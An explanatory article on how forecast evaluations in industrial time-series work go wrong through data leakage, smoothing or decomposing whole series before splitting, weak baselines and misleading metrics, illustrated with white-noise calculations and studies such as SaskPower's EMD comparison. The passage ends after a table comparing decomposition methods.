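# Evaluation pitfalls in industrial time-series forecasting: smoothing before splitting, data leakage and the choice of forecast horizon

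## How an industrial forecast is made and scored

Industrial time-series forecasting predicts a machine's or plant's future readings from its past ones. The predicted quantity may be a bearing temperature, a wind farm's output, the load on a power grid or a turbine's remaining operating hours. Engineers use these forecasts to plan maintenance, schedule generators and catch a part before it overheats. Before a model is used, its developers usually test it on past data withheld from training, measure how far its predictions are from the actual values, and take that error as an estimate of the error in use. This estimate can be far too low for reasons that have little to do with the model.

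One example will serve for the basic terms: a compressor whose temperature a sensor logs once a minute.

### From a sensor log to training pairs

Suppose it is 14:00 and an operator wants to know the compressor's temperature at 14:30. The *forecast origin* is the moment of forecasting, here 14:00, and only data available by then may enter the forecast. The *forecast horizon* is the distance from the origin to the predicted value: 30 steps, or 30 minutes. Both figures matter, since one step means a minute in this log and an hour in an hourly one. The *lookback window* is the stretch of past values that the model receives as input. With a window of 60 steps, those are the readings from 13:01 to 14:00. In symbols,

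ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ)

where t is the origin, h the horizon, X(t) the data available at t, g the model and θ the parameters that training adjusts. The hat marks a prediction.

A model learns from many such cases, which the analyst cuts from one long log. The analyst takes the first 60 readings as the input window and the reading 30 minutes after the window's end as the target, then shifts both forward by one minute and repeats. A day of 1,440 readings yields 1,351 input-target pairs (1,440 − 60 − 30 + 1). The *stride* is the number of steps between the starts of successive windows. At a stride of one, neighbouring pairs share 59 of their 60 inputs, so the 1,351 pairs provide much less evidence than 1,351 independent pairs would.

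Developers divide the data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They then compare versions of the model on the validation set, say with windows of 60 and 120 minutes, and keep the best. Finally, they measure its error on the test set. A developer who looks at the test error, adjusts the model and tests again is using the test set as a second validation set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, calls this test-set erosion and describes its symptom as a test score that rises from version to version without a matching gain on independent data.

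### Error measures and baselines

Write y for a measured temperature, ŷ for its forecast and n for the number of forecasts in the test. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the root:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)² ]

For a temperature forecast, mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in degrees, but RMSE weights large misses more heavily. Four forecasts that miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 °C have an MAE of 2 °C and an RMSE of about 2.6 °C. For a compressor that trips at a fixed temperature, the 5 °C miss may matter most, in which case RMSE is the better measure.

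R-squared compares the squared misses with the spread of the test values around their own mean, ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and predicting the test-period mean throughout would give an R² of 0. That mean is an easy baseline to beat for any series that wanders. In a random walk, for example, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. Over 1,000 steps, the values have on average about 167 times the variance of a single step, so a forecaster who merely repeats the latest value, one step ahead, will typically reach an R² of around 0.99. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, a review of evaluation errors in machine-learning work on forecasting, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) single out R² as misleading because it can be close to 1 on a series with no predictable pattern.

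What a user needs is a comparison with something simple that could really have run. *Skill* is the fraction of a baseline's error that the model removes:

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline)

If the baseline misses the compressor's temperature by 2.0 °C on average and the model by 1.5 °C, the skill is 0.25. A skill of zero means no improvement, and a negative skill means the baseline was better. Both errors have to be calculated on the same test values, at the same horizon and with the same measure. The skill also depends on which measure is used, because a model that cuts the RMSE by 25% cuts the mean squared error, which is the RMSE squared, by 44%.

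Two baselines recur below. The *persistence forecast*, often called the naive forecast, predicts the last observed value for every future step. If the compressor is at 71 °C at 14:00, the forecast for 14:30 is 71 °C. The *seasonal naive forecast* repeats the last observed cycle, so for a machine with a daily rhythm, the forecast for 14:30 today is the reading from 14:30 yesterday, 1,440 steps earlier. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, no forecast does better than the seasonal naive one when each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise. Similarly, no forecast does better than persistence on a random walk.

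These baselines are harder to beat than they look. When Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk and forecast it with three machine-learning methods, the RMSE was 1.01 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), 1.00 for a support vector machine and 0.98 for a neural network. Persistence did better, at 0.96. They also examined a published benchmark of daily exchange rates, on which the reported mean squared error of a neural network called Autoformer was 1.447 at a horizon of 720 days. Its developers had not tried persistence, which scores 0.817. A later network, FiLM, appeared to beat persistence with a reported error of 0.727, but five attempts to reproduce that figure with the published code gave between 1.100 and 1.491.

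Most machines are more predictable than currencies, which are an extreme case. But Hewamalage and colleagues say that wind speed and wind power also behave much like random walks, though to a lesser extent. Persistence is too weak a baseline for series with strong cycles. In forecasts of hourly electricity consumption 960 hours ahead, the neural network Informer had a mean squared error of 0.582, against 1.370 for ARIMA, a standard statistical model, in a version that could not represent the daily, weekly and yearly cycles. When the reviewers let ARIMA represent those cycles, its error fell to 0.433.

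Plots are a poor substitute for this arithmetic. A persistence forecast that is refreshed at every reading follows the measured curve with a slight delay. Readers mistake the small horizontal distance between the two curves for accuracy, although the error is the vertical distance.

### Dividing the data by time

In a *chronological split*, all test values come later than all training values. With a year of compressor data, a developer might train on January to September, validate on October and test on November and December. This matches real use, where the model is always applied to readings taken after its training.

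A single origin at the end of October would give only one forecast for each horizon, so luck could decide the result. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that one outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model beat a more suitable one. *Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the test from many origins. The developer forecasts from midnight on 1 November, scores the result, moves the origin forward by an hour and forecasts again using the new readings, continuing through December. Each forecast uses only the data before its origin. At each move, the developer may refit the model or just give it the new readings, and may let the training data grow or drop the oldest readings to keep its length fixed. For machine-learning models on fine-grained data, refitting at every origin usually takes too much computation.

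Most machine-learning work splits data into training and test sets at random, which is sound when the records are independent, as when each describes a different compressor inspected once. Successive sensor readings are not independent, because the temperature at 14:30 is nearly the same as at 14:29 and 14:31. If a random split puts 80% of the readings in the training set, 96% of the test readings will have at least one immediate neighbour there. A model can then score well by interpolating between readings it already has, which is impossible when forecasting next month's temperatures. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual of a widely used Python library for machine learning, therefore recommends testing on later observations. In its example of six observations in time order, the model trains on the first three and is tested on the fourth, then trains on the first four and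 is tested on the fifth, then trains on the first five and is tested on the sixth.

Hewamalage and colleagues note an exception to this rule. They cite work by Bergmeir and others from 2018 showing that random division remains valid for models that use only a fixed number of past values, provided the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and the model's successive errors are uncorrelated. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer random division for short series because it wastes less data. The temperatures of a compressor that ages, gets overhauled and runs hotter in July than in January are hardly stationary. No division of the old data, even a chronological one, can show how badly the model will do if an overhaul after the end of the record shifts the temperature to a new level.

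### Leakage, and the easier question

*Data leakage* is the use, in training or in inputs, of information that would be unavailable at the forecast origin, the time when the forecast is made. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defined it more generally as the introduction of information about the target that the modeller should not have. For example, a model that predicts the 14:30 temperature from the day's maximum has leakage if the maximum occurred at 16:00, even though both values are in the same row of the archive.

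A valid low error can also mislead if the developer chose an easier target than the one the operator cares about. Predicting the compressor's temperature one minute ahead is easier than predicting it 30 minutes ahead, and an hourly average is usually easier to predict than a single reading. In an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, persistence had an RMSE of 37.10 on a monthly series with a yearly cycle when the forecast origin stayed fixed at the start of the test period, and 31.23 when the origin moved forward with each new observation. Neither figure involves leakage, but the lower one assumes regular updates, so it does not apply to someone who must commit to a plan at the start.

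A user who wants the easy target can reproduce the error reported on it, but no user can reproduce an error that depends on leakage. Sometimes the stated origin alone determines which fault is present. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model whose inputs include summary statistics for the whole current day, so nobody can run it before midnight. If its developers say that staff can have the forecast at 5 p.m., the model leaks seven hours of data. If they give midnight as the origin, the score is valid, but staff who arrive at 9 a.m. are reading a forecast for the same day.

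### Preprocessing the whole series

Raw sensor data are noisy, so analysts often smooth them first. A *causal filter*, such as a trailing moving average, calculates the smoothed value at a given time using only values up to that time. A *two-sided filter*, such as a centred moving average, also uses later values. For example, an 11-minute centred average labelled 14:00 includes readings up to 14:05, so it cannot be computed at 14:00.

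Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing, decomposing or normalising a whole series before splitting it into training and test data. Decomposing means separating the series into slower and faster components that sum to the original. Normalising usually means subtracting the series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If November and December are the test period, normalising over the whole year leaks only two numbers that depend partly on those months, while decomposing can leak the shape of the curve. Hewamalage and colleagues suspect that three published forecasting papers processed the whole series before splitting it, though they write "presumably" each time.

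To measure the effect, they used a random walk, on which no method that uses only past data can be expected to beat persistence. They applied empirical mode decomposition, which separates a series into oscillations, from fast to slow, plus a remainder. They forecast each oscillation with a random forest and the remainder with ARIMA, then added the forecasts. The test covered 50 origins with a horizon of 20 steps each, or 1,000 steps in total. In one version they decomposed the entire series once at the start, and in the other they repeated the decomposition at each origin, using only the data before it.

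| Method | RMSE | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3.46 | 0 |
| Decomposition of the whole series (leakage) | 3.12 | 0.10 |
| Decomposition at each origin (no leakage) | 5.65 | −0.63 |

The slow components of the full decomposition contained information about where the series was heading, and the models used it. With this leakage, a method much worse than persistence (repeating the last value) appeared to beat it. The apparent gain over persistence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067), whereas the loss without leakage was clearly significant (p < 0.00001). The reversal matters more than the sizes of the gain and loss, which come from one simulated series and one method and will not carry over to a compressor.

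This kind of leakage also occurs in classification. The scikit-learn manual demonstrates it with 200 records, 10,000 random features and random yes-or-no labels, so accuracy should be about 0.5. Choosing the 25 most promising features from all the records before splitting them gave an accuracy of 0.76, while choosing them from the training records alone gave 0.5. The remedy there is to split the records once, at the start, and compute everything from the training part.

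Hewamalage and colleagues consider leakage harder to avoid in forecasting because the inputs and targets come from the same series, so separating the training and test sets once is not enough. The 14:30 temperature, for example, is the target of the forecast made at 14:00 and a permissible input to the one made at 14:30. In a rolling-origin test with retraining, data should therefore pass from the test set into the training set, but never before the forecast origin reaches them. The same code often handles both training and evaluation, and an outsider can hardly check that it releases each value at the right moment. Developers also need to recompute any smoothing, scaling or summary feature as the origin moves. This takes a lot of computation, which tempts them to do it once for the whole record.

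Training one model on many series at once can also leak information from the test period. Suppose one compressor's log runs to the end of August, its neighbour's stops at the end of July, and the developer holds out the last month of each for testing. The model then trains on July data from the first compressor, so a heat wave that month can inform its July test forecasts for the second. This can happen even if each series is correctly split in chronological order, so the developer has to apply one cut-off date to all of them.

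## A moving average applied to random noise

Smoothing can produce an excellent score on a series that nobody can forecast. The simplest example is *white noise*, whose values are independent and have the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose the compressor runs at a steady 70 °C and its sensor adds white noise with a standard deviation s of 2 °C. Past readings then don't help predict the next one. The best forecast is always 70 °C, with an RMSE of s, or 2 °C, and an R² of 0. Any better score must come from how the analyst prepared the data.

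### Trailing averages

Let the analyst replace each raw reading x(t) with the trailing average of the last w readings:

a(t) = [x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−w+1)] / w

Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of a(t) is s²/w. Two averages h steps apart have w − h readings in common, as long as h is below w. Those shared readings give the two averages a covariance of (w − h)s²/w², and dividing by the variance gives their correlation:

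corr[a(t), a(t+h)] = 1 − h/w

With a 10-minute average, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, although the raw readings have none.

A forecaster who has the raw log can use the overlap directly. At 14:00, nine of the ten readings in the average for 14:01 are already known, those from 13:52 to 14:00. The forecaster fills in 70 °C for the missing one. In general h of the w readings are unknown, so the error variance is hs²/w², and

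R² = 1 − (hs²/w²) / (s²/w) = 1 − h/w

RMSE = s√h / w

For w = 10 and h = 1, R² is 0.9 and the RMSE is 0.1s, or 0.2 °C. On the raw readings, the same forecaster has an R² of 0 and an RMSE of 2 °C, which is ten times larger. A factor of √10 (about 3.2) of this difference comes from averaging, which reduces the target's standard deviation to 0.63 °C. The other factor of √10 arises because nine of the ten readings in the target average are already available when the forecast is made.

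There is no leakage here, because every input was available at 14:00. The forecast gives an operator the 10-minute average for 14:01 to within about 0.2 °C, but it adds no information about the individual reading at 14:01. Calculating that reading from the forecast requires multiplying the average by ten and subtracting the nine known readings, which also multiplies the error by ten and brings it back to 2 °C.

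The difference matters if single readings have consequences. If the noise is normally distributed, about nine readings a day will exceed 75 °C, but the 10-minute average would have to rise almost eight of its own standard deviations to reach that temperature. A forecast of the average, even with an R² of 0.9, will therefore give no warning of those readings.

Persistence is a useful check in this case. Applied to the averages, it has an RMSE of s√(2h)/w, or 0.28 °C one minute ahead, so the forecaster's skill against it is 0.29. On the raw noise, persistence has an RMSE of 2.83 °C, and a constant forecast of 70 °C again has a skill of 0.29. Smoothing has therefore raised R² from 0 to 0.9 but left the skill unchanged. Even a skill of 0.29 is unimpressive, because repeating the last value is a poor way to forecast noise. The apparent accuracy also disappears at longer horizons. R² falls linearly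 with h, to 0.5 at five minutes and to 0 at ten, where the future average no longer contains any known reading.

### Waves from lottery numbers

Slutzky (1937) demonstrated this effect in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, first published in Russian in 1927. He took the last digits of the numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery loan and calculated a ten-term moving sum. The correlation was (n−1)/n between sums one step apart, (n−2)/n between sums two steps apart, and so on, where n is the number of terms in each sum. This is the formula 1 − h/w again. He plotted part of the result beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves rose and fell in similar waves.

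The British statistician Udny Yule published a related result in the same year, using a model in which each value depends on the previous two and a random shock. The appearance of cycles in filtered random data is now called the Slutsky–Yule effect.

Smoothing makes random noise cross its mean less often. For normally distributed data, the average number of steps between crossings is π/arccos(ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values. *The Accuracy Smoothness Dilemma in Prediction* (Wildi, 2026) uses this formula, which goes back to work by Rice in 1944. The compressor's raw readings cross 70 °C every two minutes on average, and their 10-minute averages cross it every seven. On a plot of the averages, an engineer would see slow swings in temperature and might reasonably expect a good model to follow them.

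Contrary to the usual account, Pollock argues in *Spurious Cycles in Macroeconomic Data* that the filters econometricians now commonly use cannot induce spurious fluctuations. The argument has some merit, since a linear filter only strengthens or weakens oscillations that are already present, and white noise contains all of them in equal strength. One could say that the moving average uncovers the slow waves by removing the fast ones. The dispute doesn't affect the forecast score, because the correlation between neighbouring averages is 0.9 under either description.

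### Centred averages

A centred average takes m readings from each side:

c(t) = [x(t−m) + … + x(t) + … + x(t+m)] / w, with w = 2m + 1

In this case the inputs themselves can contain the answer. When the window moves forward by one step, it gains one reading and loses one, and everything else cancels. The change in the average therefore reveals the difference between the new reading and the old one. Rearranged for the new reading, this gives

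x(t+h) = w[c(t+h−m) − c(t+h−m−1)] + x(t+h−w)

For every h up to m, both averages on the right-hand side are labelled t or earlier, and the raw reading there is also in the past. A row labelled 14:00 can therefore appear to contain only past data and still determine the next m raw readings exactly.

We can check this with the series 4, 7, 1, 9 and w = 3, so m = 1. The centred average is (4 + 7 + 1)/3 = 4 at the second position and (7 + 1 + 9)/3 = 17/3 at the third. From these two averages and the first value, a forecaster at the third position can calculate the fourth value as 3 × (17/3 − 4) + 4 = 9.

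Ordinary regression will find this formula, because it is linear with fixed weights of w, −w and 1. The leak remains even if the model is not given the raw log. The model then lacks x(t+h−w), but it can apply the same formula repeatedly to earlier readings, and the uncertainty about the starting level averages out. On white noise, eight window lengths of smoothed values are enough to reduce the error in the "future" raw reading to a third of s or less.

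In live use, the centred average delays the forecast. A forecast for 14:30 that needs the 11-minute centred average labelled 14:00 has to wait until 14:05, so its real lead time is 25 minutes, not the nominal 30. In general, the lead time is h − m, where h is the nominal horizon and m is how far the averaging window extends past its label. With a nominal horizon of one minute, the lead time is −4 minutes, so the forecast for 14:01 arrives at 14:05.

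The white-noise compressor lets us separate the effect of the leak from that of the easier target. The table gives the best possible scores for a nominal forecast made at 14:00 for 14:01, with 11-minute averages and s = 2 °C.

| Target for 14:01 | Latest reading used | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 14:00 | 0 | 2.00 °C |
| Trailing average | 14:00 | 0.91 | 0.18 °C |
| Centred average | 14:00 | 0.45 | 0.45 °C |
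| Centred average | 14:05 (leakage) | 0.91 | 0.18 °C |
| Raw reading | 14:05 (leakage) | 1 | 0 °C |

The centred average for 14:01 runs from 13:56 to 14:06, so five of its eleven readings are known at 14:00. This makes the target easier to predict and gives an R² of 0.45 without any leakage. Using the centred average as an input as well adds five future readings and doubles the R² to 0.91. A forecast of the trailing average gets the same score without leakage, because a centred series is a trailing series with its labels moved m steps earlier. One therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the score, and needs to know when each value became available or to alter a later reading and see whether an earlier input changes.

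A leak of this sort does not always produce a suspiciously perfect result. Elder (2017), in *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future*, describes a trading system that he examined for a client considering an investment. It was 70% accurate in forecasting whether a market index would rise or fall the next day. The developers were secretive, but Elder eventually reproduced the system's output exactly with a three-day moving average of prices. The average was centred on the current day, so it included the next day's price.

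This leak alone would be expected to give an accuracy of about 70%. If the index is a random walk with normally distributed steps, and the system predicts a rise whenever the centred average has gone up since the day before, the change in the average is a third of the sum of three daily steps. One of these is tomorrow's step, and the correlation ρ between it and the change in the average is 1/√3. The probability that the two have the same sign is 0.5 + arcsin(ρ)/π, a formula that Wildi also uses, which gives 69.6%. Elder does not give the system's decision rule, so the close match may be luck. If the system instead compared the centred average with today's price, it would be right 75% of the time. With that rule, dropping yesterday's price from the average would make every prediction correct, which fits Elder's remark that the developers could have reached 100% by leaving out one input.

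### Why splitting first is no cure

Splitting the data before smoothing them, as Hewamalage and colleagues advise, is not enough with a centred average. If November and December are the test period in the year of compressor data, smoothing the whole year first with a centred 11-minute window puts readings from November into the last five smoothed values of October. Smoothing each part separately keeps the November readings out of those five values.

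The test period, however, contains 87,840 readings, and nearly every one can serve as a forecast origin. At each of these origins except the last, the current smoothed value still includes later readings. Those readings also belong to the test set, so this leak occurs without any data crossing the split. The training rows have the same defect, so the model learns to extract future readings from the averages, which improves its test score. Decomposition methods, which often contain two-sided filters, can fail in the same way.

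A trailing filter can run across the split because its October averages contain no November data. The 10-minute average for 00:03 on 1 November includes six readings from 31 October, but the plant already had all of them at 00:03. Restarting the filter at midnight is unnecessary and would remove the first nine minutes of the test. The developer still has to remove training pairs whose target falls in November, as they would without smoothing.

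### A grid forecast with half the error

A limited search found no published industrial study that scores the same forecasts against both raw and smoothed readings. The nearest case is a 2020 blog post, *If It Were Not for the Data, Everything Would Be Great*, by Rich Simons, a forecaster at Itron, which supplies metering and forecasting software to utilities. Simons was forecasting load in 15-minute intervals on a transmission grid that serves millions of customers. Each forecast used the loads from the previous four intervals, along with weather and calendar data. The error jumped at every fourth interval, which led Simons to conclude that somebody had constructed the data rather than measured them.

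Simons then smoothed the loads with a five-point centred Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a low-degree polynomial to the points in a moving window and takes its value at the centre. The five weights are −3, 12, 17, 12 and −3, each divided by 35. With the smoothed data, the mean absolute percentage error of identical models fell from 0.50% to 0.27% and the jumps largely disappeared, which Simons presented as a success.

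White noise gives some idea of how much of that gain the filter could produce by itself. Passing noise through these five weights and predicting each smoothed value from the previous four gives a best possible RMSE of 0.53s, compared with s for the raw noise. That is a 47% fall, close to the 46% fall in Itron's error. Most of the fall for noise comes from the easier target, since a forecaster with only the raw readings up to the origin could reach 0.60s on the smoothed noise. The rest comes from leakage, because the smoothed load for 12:00 includes the loads for 12:15 and 12:30.

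Grid load is far from white noise, and Itron's models used much more information than four past values. The smoothing may also have repaired a real fault in the data. But the comparison cannot show that forecasts of actual load improved, because the smoothing changed the target as well as the inputs. To show that, Simons would have had to score both sets of forecasts against the same loads and smooth the inputs with a filter that uses no data from after the forecast origin.

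Forecasters still filter data before forecasting. In *Legendre Memory Unit with A Multi-Slice Compensation Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start their method for wind-farm clusters by applying a weighted mean filter to each farm's wind speeds. Before using an error figure from work of this kind, a reader needs to check whether the filter uses later values and whether the errors are measured against the measured speeds or the filtered ones.

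### Averages worth forecasting

Sometimes the user needs to forecast the average itself. If a permit limits a plant's mean emissions over each hour, the correct target is the hourly mean rather than single readings. The developer should still state how much of the hour has already passed when the forecast is made. When readings taken every minute are white noise, a forecast of the mean from 14:00 to 15:00 has an R² of 0 if made at 14:00 and 0.75 if made at 14:45. Both figures are valid, but the later forecast leaves the operator only 15 minutes of the hour to react.

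Two-sided filters are also suitable for analysing past data. In an example from TU Delft's *Appendix on Moving Average (optional)*, a centred average of nine points cuts the variance of the noise from 9 to 1 and makes the underlying cycle easier to see. An engineer investigating last month's overheating has good reason to use readings from before and after it.

For live forecasts, a causal filter can remove much of the noise, but it adds a delay. A trailing average of width w lags (w − 1)/2 steps behind a steady trend. Suppose the compressor is warming by 0.1 °C a minute. A single reading estimates its current temperature with an RMSE of 2 °C. The 10-minute trailing average has a noise error of 0.63 °C and runs 0.45 °C too low, for a combined RMSE of 0.78 °C. An hour-long average is nearly free of noise, but it runs 2.95 °C too low, which makes it worse than the raw reading. The best width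 depends on how fast the temperature changes, and the developer has to choose it without looking at the test set.

One can also smooth the forecasts instead of the inputs. In *Prediction of rare events in the operation of household equipment* (2023), averaging the last ten predicted probabilities cut the number of false alarms from 71 to 3, but recall, the share of real events that the model detected, fell from 0.84 to 0.73. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how serious a missed event is. Performance fell less in a retail study, *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026), where the strongest smoothing of successive forecasts raised the RMSE by about 1.7% to 2.3% relative to a standard model, XGBoost.

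Wildi expresses this trade-off mathematically. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is often noisier than the series it predicts. In one example, each value of the target is a fresh random shock plus half of the previous shock. The best one-step forecast is half of the latest shock, so the forecasts are white noise even though neighbouring values of the target are correlated. If an operator acts whenever a forecast changes sign, this noise causes false alarms. *Sign Accuracy, Mean-Squared Error and the Rate of Zero Crossings* (Wildi, 2026) therefore presents a method in which the user specifies how long the forecast should stay on one side of zero on average. The method then finds the causal filter that meets this requirement with the highest correlation with the target. Requiring a smoother forecast than the most accurate one always reduces accuracy.

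Wildi's framework also allows a two-sided filter in forecasting. The target may be a centred average that includes future values, as long as the predictor uses only readings already available. For the compressor's noise, this means estimating the 11-minute average centred on 14:00 when the clock reaches 14:00 and six of its eleven readings are known. The best estimate has a modest R² of 0.55 and falls on the correct side of 70 °C about 76% of the time, but an operator would get this accuracy in live use.

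Using later data is tempting because it improves the estimate. Lee, Rempala and Schnell (2026), in *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation*, estimated the prevalence of infection at Ohio State University from a testing programme's daily results. They used a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from past data with each new measurement, and a Kalman smoother, which then revises earlier estimates using later measurements. They prove that, under their model and with the same parameters, the smoother's variance is never greater than the filter's. They offer the filter for real-time estimates and the smoother only for retrospective summaries.

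A two-sided filter can even be used in live forecasting if it is rerun whenever a new observation arrives. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) did this in *EpiFlow* to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia from the amount of virus in wastewater. They smoothed the wastewater series with a Savitzky–Golay filter. At the end of the series, where the filter has no later values, they filled in the smoothed values from the fitted polynomial. They did not smooth the admissions they were forecasting, and they refitted their models at each forecast origin using only the data available by then.

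Under this procedure, the newest smoothed value is rougher than the older ones and changes as later weeks are added. The model therefore trains on cleaner inputs than it gets when forecasting. In the training rows, an input may also contain a measurement from after the week it helps to predict. Both problems can make the forecasts worse, but they cannot make the test score look better than it should, because each test forecast uses only data up to its origin.

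Adiga and colleagues found that models using the smoothed wastewater signal generally did better than those using the raw one. During surges, their main model's 95% intervals for four weeks ahead contained the actual number of admissions 65.9% of the time, against 43.1% for an ARIMA model that used only past admissions. Both figures are far below the intended 95%, and the gap between them reflects the wastewater data and the different type of model as well as the smoothing. The team also tested the effect of the laboratory reporting its measurements one or two weeks late, as had happened several times. The forecasts got worse but still beat ARIMA.

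## Load and wind power in Saskatchewan: decomposing the series before splitting it

Power-system forecasters often decompose a load or wind-power series, forecast each component and add up the forecasts. They expect a daily cycle, a weekly cycle and a slow drift each to be easier to predict than their sum. Many decompose the whole series once and only then divide the components into training and test sets.

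Safari, Price and Chung (2020), in *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much decomposing a series before splitting it makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. Two of the three worked at SaskPower, the electricity utility of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. The study used the utility's load data and the output of a wind farm in the province.

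### How empirical mode decomposition works

The method they examined, empirical mode decomposition, builds its components from the peaks and troughs of the series. It has five steps:

1. Find every local maximum and minimum, meaning every reading that is higher or lower than both its neighbours.
2. Draw a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the maxima and another through the minima. These are the upper and lower envelopes.
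3. Average the two envelopes at each time step and subtract this average from the series.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the result until the average of the envelopes is close to zero everywhere. This repetition is known as sifting. What remains swings evenly around zero and is the first and fastest component.
5. Subtract that component from the series and start again on the remainder. Stop when the remainder only rises or only falls, or after a preset number of components.

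The components and the final remainder add up to the original series:

x(t) = c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + c_K(t) + r(t)

Here c₁ is the fastest component, c_K the slowest and r the remainder. A series of N readings gives at most log₂ N components, so a year of hourly data gives at most 13.

When a series is noisy, this procedure can put fast and slow oscillations into the same component. Safari and colleagues therefore used a refinement that adds artificial noise to the series before decomposing it, repeats this many times with fresh noise and averages the components. The noise comes in pairs of opposite sign, so it cancels in the average.

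### Why the latest values keep changing

Step 1 has a problem at the end of the series. Suppose the load at 17:00 is the highest of the day so far. If it falls by 18:00, then 17:00 is a local maximum and the upper envelope has to pass through it. If the load keeps rising, 17:00 is not a maximum. A forecaster at 17:00 cannot know which will happen, so the software has to extrapolate the series.

The guess also affects earlier hours, because moving one point of a cubic spline bends the whole curve. If the points are evenly spaced, the effect shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 from one interval to the next. It becomes negligible after a few intervals, which is a short time in a fast component but several weeks in one with a weekly rhythm, where the peaks are seven days apart. Errors in the faster components also carry over into the slower ones, because the method calculates the slower ones from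 what remains after the faster ones are subtracted.

Safari and colleagues demonstrated this with two days of wind power data ending at midnight on 1 April 2019. They decomposed the data twice, once with the later readings included and once with a straight-line extrapolation in their place. The two versions of each component diverged towards midnight, and in the slower components they diverged well before then.

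When someone decomposes the full archive later, the 18:00 load is already known. The component values stored for 17:00 then depend on whether the load rose or fell by 18:00, which is what a one-hour forecast made at 17:00 has to predict.

### The SaskPower results

The load series contained hourly averages for the whole system from January 2015 to January 2016. The wind series came from the 20 MW Summerberry wind farm and ran from February 2019 to February 2020. Safari and colleagues used 80% of each series for training and validation and the remaining 20%, roughly ten weeks, for testing. All forecasts were one hour ahead.

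They tried two types of model. An extreme learning machine is a small neural network whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, so that training only has to fit the output weights. Support vector regression fits a smooth function and ignores errors below a chosen size. Each model went through three tests:

- In the leaky test, they decomposed the whole series and then divided the components into training and test sets.
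- In the realistic test, they first decomposed only the training period. They then added the test hours one at a time, decomposed the lengthened series again after each addition and forecast the next hour.
- In the plain test, they forecast the original series without decomposing it.

For load, the table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual value. It gives the RMSE for wind because wind output can be zero, which makes a percentage error impossible to calculate. The wind errors are presumably in megawatts, although the paper states no unit.

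| Series | Model | Leaky test | Realistic test | No decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (MAPE) | Extreme learning machine | 0.58% | 3.21% | 1.18% |
| Load (MAPE) | Support vector regression | 0.68% | 2.77% | 1.12% |
| Wind (RMSE) | Extreme learning machine | 0.88 | 3.18 | 2.25 |
| Wind (RMSE) | Support vector regression | 0.93 | 3.24 | 2.18 |

Decomposition ranked first in every leaky test but last in every realistic one. A developer who ran only the leaky test with the extreme learning machine would conclude that decomposition halves the load error and cuts the wind error by 61%. In live use, it would make the load error 2.7 times that of the plain model and the wind error 41% higher.

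The order of the three tests is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps, because each result comes from one series and one test period of about ten weeks. Safari and colleagues also did not report a persistence forecast, which is a strong baseline for wind power one hour ahead, so even the plain models may have had little skill.

Some of the loss in the realistic test probably arose because the models trained on cleaner inputs than they received when forecasting, as with the smoothed wastewater series. Safari and colleagues decomposed the training period all at once, so later readings steadied nearly every training value, whereas the test inputs came from the end of the series, where there were no later readings. They updated the models as new hours arrived, but a few extra rows cannot outweigh thousands of clean ones. The figure of 3.21% therefore applies to a model that is trained with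 hindsight and then deployed. A model trained on components as distorted as the test inputs might do better.

Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*, measured this mismatch on 66 years of monthly flow in China's Wei River. They treated the decomposition of the full record as the truth and compared it with the decomposition a forecaster would have had at the time. The errors were small in the training period, except near its end, and much larger in the later period, where each value was the last in the series when it was decomposed.

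### Earlier and later tests

This was an early result for electricity, but hydrologists had already found the same thing. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested six models on monthly streamflow, each combining decomposition with a standard forecasting method. In the hindcast experiment, where the decomposition included the validation period, all six were more accurate than the same methods without decomposition. They were all less accurate in the forecast experiment, where the decomposition excluded that period. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the combined models were unsuitable for forecasting monthly streamflow in their study.

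Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024) later made the most extensive comparison. *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction* used six datasets: wave height, wind speed, humidity, solar radiation, air pressure and temperature. Their main model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It predicted each value from the previous 12. Besides empirical mode decomposition, they tried a wavelet transform and singular spectrum analysis, which extracts recurring patterns from overlapping stretches of the series.

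Their wind data were hourly speeds from a station off the east coast of the United States. The mean squared error was 1.66 for persistence and 1.54 for the LSTM without decomposition.

| Decomposition added to the LSTM | Whole series (leakage) | Only data up to the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical mode decomposition | 0.33 | 1.98 |
| Wavelet transform | 0.13 | 1.80 |
| Singular spectrum analysis | 0.004 | 1.83 |

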